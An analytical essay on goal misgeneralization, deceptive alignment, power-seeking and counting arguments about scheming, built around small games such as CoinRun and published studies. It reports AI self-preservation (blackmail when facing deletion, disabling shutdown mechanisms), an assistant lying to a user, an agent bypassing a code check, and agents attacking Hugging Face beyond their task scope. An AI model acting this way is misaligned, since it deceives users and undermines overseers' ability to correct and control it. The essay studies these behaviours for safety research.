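Shah and colleagues measured the difference with their agent that follows a partner from sphere to sphere. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this game usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. When the partner took the spheres in the wrong order, the trained agent's reward fell well below zero, because it skilfully got round obstacles to follow the partner and incurred penalties. Its input also included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect that something was wrong.

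The partner chose the bad route, though, and a rule such as "stay close to the partner" would explain why the agent took it. The environment determined the destination, as it did for Cummins's chess program, whose opponents forced its queen out early. Competence increases the harm a policy could do, but doesn't imply that the policy will head for the worst outcome. In CoinRun, for example, a policy that competently runs to the right misses a coin at worst.

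An agent can also do harm without a misleading partner. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. The agent kept learning as it played, and once it got better at chopping, it usually cut down the whole forest. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where an empty forest never grew back, the agent still cut down every tree, and nothing it learned afterwards could help. The rule "chop any tree within reach" is enough to explain this behavior.

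They also imagine an assistant that schedules Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic she usually met her friends in restaurants, so it learned to book restaurants rather than whatever she preferred. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and it still tries to book a table. A crude rule about booking restaurants could do that too. But in their invented dialogue the assistant also tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the disease, and she agrees to go. We would expect that lie from a system that looks for whatever will get Alice to the restaurant, but the crude rule gives no reason to expect it.

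### Choosing means to an end

Many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An assistant that books restaurants, one that wants people to click "merge" and one that wants to prove theorems would each achieve less if somebody switched it off. Money and computing power would help all three. We can therefore predict some of what a capable system will do without knowing its goal. Langosco and colleagues rely on this when they warn that systems with misaligned goals may seek power and deceive their operators "for instrumental reasons".

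The prediction assumes that the system aims at the same outcome in new situations, has some idea of what would prevent that outcome, and chooses its actions accordingly. A habit of moving right satisfies none of these assumptions. If a programmer is about to stop the CoinRun agent, nothing on its screen changes. Even if an off switch appeared in the level, a rule about pits and monsters would not make the character avoid it.

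Deception requires even more. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "deceptive alignment" for a mesa-optimizer that has the wrong objective but behaves as its training rewards, so that training will not change that objective. They gave three conditions for this:

- Its objective must concern what happens after the present update to its weights.
- It must understand that training is selecting it for some base objective, and know roughly what that objective is.
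- It must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

The CoinRun agent has no memory of the previous frame, let alone a model of its own training, so there is no reason to think it meets any of these conditions. The maze network is no closer to meeting them, even if its cheese channels count as a target representation.

Shah and colleagues imagined a model that behaves well to avoid being shut down, so no test of its behaviour in training can expose it. However, they point out that such a model must know that its designers don't want what it is planning, and that researchers could look for this knowledge inside it. A policy that only follows a bad habit has no such knowledge, so a search for hidden intentions would miss it. The mechanism therefore affects which safeguard to choose as well as what harm to expect.

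A deceptive system might have the goal slot and separate engine discussed earlier. Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness in *Scheming AIs*, the 2023 report that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes. He contrasts it with a "messy" kind, in which a system's goals are tangled up with the heuristics it uses to pursue them. Messiness complicates the arguments about power but does not refute them, since people are presumably messy in this sense and still make long plans and hide them from others. A messy system might protect itself in circumstances like those that shaped its heuristics but not in others.

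An AI system could also deceive people without working out that deception would be useful. Belrose and Pope, who think that talk of goals only summarizes behaviour, expect an AI system to reproduce patterns in its training data, including patterns that people describe as pursuing a goal. Human writing often describes people who lie to keep a job or avoid getting caught. On this view, a language model might lie too, but we would expect it to do so in situations that resemble the ones in that writing, rather than wherever a lie would serve some hidden aim.

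### What retargetability implies

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, tried to derive power-seeking from something weaker than the rational pursuit of a goal. In their Pac-Man example, Pac-Man dies if he goes left into a ghost, but can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is best in two of the six possible orders and eating a fruit is best in the other four, so an agent that maximizes utility stays alive under most of them.

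They then generalize this from utilities to any parameter θ that influences a decision, such as the reward function that designers give to a training process. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The process is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for any θ that makes A more likely than B, there are n rearrangements of θ that make B more likely than A. The rearranged parameters must be ones that the process accepts, and rearranging different parameters, or the same one in different ways, must never give the same result. The theorem concerns all the rearrangements of any given θ:

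(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

For Pac-Man, A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2.

A maze can have a larger n. Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with a door on each side that will lock behind it. There are 3 squares beyond the left door and 27 beyond the right. If training can produce a mouse that goes to whichever square its designers reward, then the mouse goes right for 27 of the 30 possible targets, and n is 9. Turner and Tadepalli would say the mouse seeks power when it goes right, by which they mean that it moves to states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions.

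The theorem doesn't require search or a target representation. Choosing an outcome at random counts as retargetable, because it picks a fruit two thirds of the time whatever the utilities are. A "stubborn" rule that always chooses the ghost does not count. Turner and Tadepalli specify that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. CoinRun training seems to be at least somewhat retargetable, since moving the coins in some training levels changed where the agents went, but each finished policy can still be a fixed habit.

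So the result gives less support to fears about power-hungry systems than the paper's title suggests. A mouse with a look-up table can walk through the right-hand door without registering that more squares lie beyond it. The tendency is a pattern across many possible training runs, and it doesn't require any single mouse to have a drive to keep its options open. A result about most parameters also doesn't show that the behavior is likely in practice, because designers don't pick rewards at random. If they always put the cheese beyond the left-hand door, the mouse will go left. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a trained network may not be optimizing its reward function at all.

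### Counting possible goals

Someone who does infer "probably" from "most" is making a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the form this way: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Carlsmith considered such an argument about schemers, systems that pursue ulterior motives while pretending to be aligned. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will behave well in training for strategic reasons. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

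Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. They take a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so an enormous number of functions fit the examples. Almost all of these functions fail on other pairs, since one picked at random would get each new sum right with a probability of 1 in 19,999. Counting functions therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to generalize. Networks that fit the training data but generalize badly also exist. Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding networks for failing on held-out data, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalize well.

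Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. Its answer depends on how we divide the outcomes. If we treat the six faces of a die as equally likely, each has a one-in-six chance, but if we treat every orientation in space as equally likely, we should expect the die to come to rest on a corner. Someone could defend counting goals but not behaviours by arguing that goals are more fundamental, so Belrose and Pope then argue against goal realism.

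One reply from defenders of counting is to count settings of the weights instead of functions, since training adjusts weights. Like the earlier guess that training favours simple goals, this way of counting favours functions that depend on fewer weights, so it can predict that networks generalize. But it no longer shows that schemers are more numerous, unless scheming is also simple in this sense.

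Others replied that overfitting was a serious problem until researchers found methods that solved it. The success of those methods doesn't show that it was unreasonable to expect overfitting beforehand, and nobody has shown that scheming has a comparable solution. This seems a fair reply to the parody, but it gives no estimate of how likely scheming is.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relied more on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there simply seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. They answered that people could once have argued the same about overfitting. They also listed reasons why training might disfavour schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must switch its behaviour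 abruptly when it sees an opportunity. They added that scheming seems to need long chains of reasoning that would be hard to fit into a shallow network. This last point is less persuasive for models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread it over many forward passes.

The coin experiment only partly supports either side. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with several random seeds, so training wasn't simply picking at random from the huge number of functions that fit the training levels, which supports Belrose and Pope. But training consistently produced a policy that ignored the coin, so a strong bias towards simple, orderly policies doesn't necessarily lead to the intended one.

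Belrose and Pope think training only has to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to encounter. They compare such a system to a frog, which can catch flies without an inner goal that specifies flies rather than small black dots. This is reasonable for frogs in ponds, where most small black dots are flies. But goal misgeneralization concerns situations that training did not cover, where the difference between a fly and a dot may matter a lot.

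### A wall across the level

The CoinRun agent offers a way to compare the possible mechanisms. Suppose someone builds a wall across the middle of a level, too high to jump, and adds a ledge that leads over it. The character can get onto the ledge only by first walking left. Three hypotheses about the network predict different behaviour:

| What the network does | If the ledge starts two steps to the left | If the ledge starts fifty steps to the left | If someone changes its target to a place on the left |
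|---|---|---|---|
| Presses right and jumps at obstacles | stays at the wall | stays at the wall | has no target to change |
| Represents the end of the level and steers straight towards it | stays at the wall | stays at the wall | goes left |
| Searches ten steps ahead for the way that gets it closest to the end | climbs over | stays at the wall | looks for a route to the left |

The habit might get the character over the wall by luck, because the policy sometimes picks an unlikely action. But if it presses left 2 percent of the time and needs to do so five times in a row, the chance of starting such a run at any given step is about three in a billion. The character will almost certainly still be at the wall when the level ends after 1,000 steps. A policy that steers towards a target without searching may occasionally step back, but it will then turn round because every step left takes the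 character further from the end.

All three agents get stuck when the ledge is far away, so getting stuck doesn't rule out search. Climbing over the wall doesn't prove search either if the training levels contained similar ledges and the agent could have learned a habit of backing away from high walls. The test is most informative when the obstacle is new but the agent has already learned everything it needs to get past it. The wall-jumping that Armstrong and colleagues observed doesn't help much here, because there was no way around that wall.

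We can also turn the wall into a simple off switch, a gate that permanently freezes any character that passes through unless the character has first stepped on a plate to the left. An agent that searches, and has learned what gates and plates do, will step on the plate because a frozen character can't get any further right. It would be disabling its off switch without any desire to survive. An agent that only has the habit, or that steers towards the end without search, would go straight into the gate. Training on many such levels could teach any of these agents to step on the plate, but without that training we have reason to expect it only from the agent that searches.

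### How far a goal description keeps working

A middle position holds that the danger depends on how well a goal description still predicts the agent's behavior when circumstances change and obstacles appear. If "it wants to get to the end" still predicts what the agent does after someone blocks the usual route, adds a gate and hides the plate, we should take the description seriously whatever the mechanism. There is little reason to use the description to predict deception if it fails as soon as the agent meets an unfamiliar wall.

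*If we had a misalignment warning shot* applies this idea to current language models. It takes an "intentional-stance-like view", treating motivations as simple factors that help explain behaviour across many contexts. In its opening example, a company catches a model deleting code that monitors the model's actions. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them would play the same part as the wall in CoinRun. The filter should be enough if the model was only trying to make the program faster, but if the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter.

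The post reviews ten alarming cases for which investigators found more benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 percent of runs when it faced deletion. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18 percent. A strong drive for self-preservation shouldn't depend so heavily on one instruction, although the remaining 18 percent still needs an explanation. In another case, models solving math problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. They stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems.

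Some motives are better supported by evidence. The language model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software, but the check blocked its work because of the many errors already there. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. If this was laziness, the model should have done it less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it was also trying to deceive the developer, it should have preferred a narrow review that would miss the workaround, but it never did. The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, though it acknowledges that the model might have recognized the test or misunderstood it.

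Investigators already use this kind of reasoning after serious incidents. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The break-in alone fits either motive, so the investigators relied on the agents' messages and written reasoning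 to choose between them. They found that the agents knew the attack was out of scope but joined because they thought it would help the group's attempts to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. These conclusions are tentative because METR had to leave much of the analysis to another AI model, which often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

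The middle position works least well in the most dangerous cases, because nobody can safely test whether a system would seize power by giving it a real opportunity. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that a competent misaligned model will probably act where it has a plausible excuse, and may recognize unrealistic tests. Predicting what it would do with a real opportunity therefore takes some understanding of how it makes decisions. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post from a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly argues that gathering evidence about theories of misalignment requires modelling how AI systems decide. On this view, finding an internal goal would be a good reason to expect a system's behaviour to persist where nobody has tested it, even though the goal isn't what makes the system dangerous.

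### From small games to large models

The small games show that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. One clear example is enough to establish this, however small the network is.

The games don't measure how often this failure happens in large models. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce it. They would like someone to vary, one at a time, features that stayed constant in training, and count how often a model then pursues the wrong goal. This is easy in CoinRun, where the designers could move the coin. It is harder for a model that works in the outside world, because the constant features include the absence of a major war and many others that nobody has thought to list.

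It also isn't reassuring that no CoinRun agent has tried to gain power or deceive anyone, because the character can run and jump but can't acquire resources or communicate with the people who run the game. A large language model can know that it is a trained network and reason at length about what its developers will do. To find out whether it has a dangerous goal, researchers have to study that model.

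The remedy for the CoinRun agents may not work on a deceptive model either. Placing coins randomly improved the agents because they then sometimes lost reward by running past the coin. A deceptive model would already behave well in training, so more varied examples might give the training algorithm nothing to correct.
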